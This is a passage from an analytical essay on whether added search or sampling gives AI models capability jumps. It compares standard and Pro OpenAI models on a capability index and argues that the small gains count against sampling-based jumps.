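The two historical jumps differ somewhat from the one that advocates of hybrids predict. In Go, the new part was the learned network, and reasoning models learned to search during training. The success of reasoning models suggests that general networks had lacked something valuable, but also that designers did not have to supply it as a separate part. Epoch notes that longer answers, more reinforcement learning and more computation at test time all arrived within a few months, so the source of the gain is uncertain.

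Some later entries in the index come closer to testing added search. OpenAI's Pro models spend more computation on each answer than the standard versions, possibly by generating several attempts and comparing them. These are the differences between the two:

| Model | Standard | Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
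| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

Even the largest difference equals less than three months of progress at 14 points a year. The differences have grown but are still small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. If these models compare attempts, they probably lack an exact verifier for most questions. The small gains are therefore evidence against a jump from more sampling and comparison, but not against one from a dependable verifier for every kind of task, which nobody has built.
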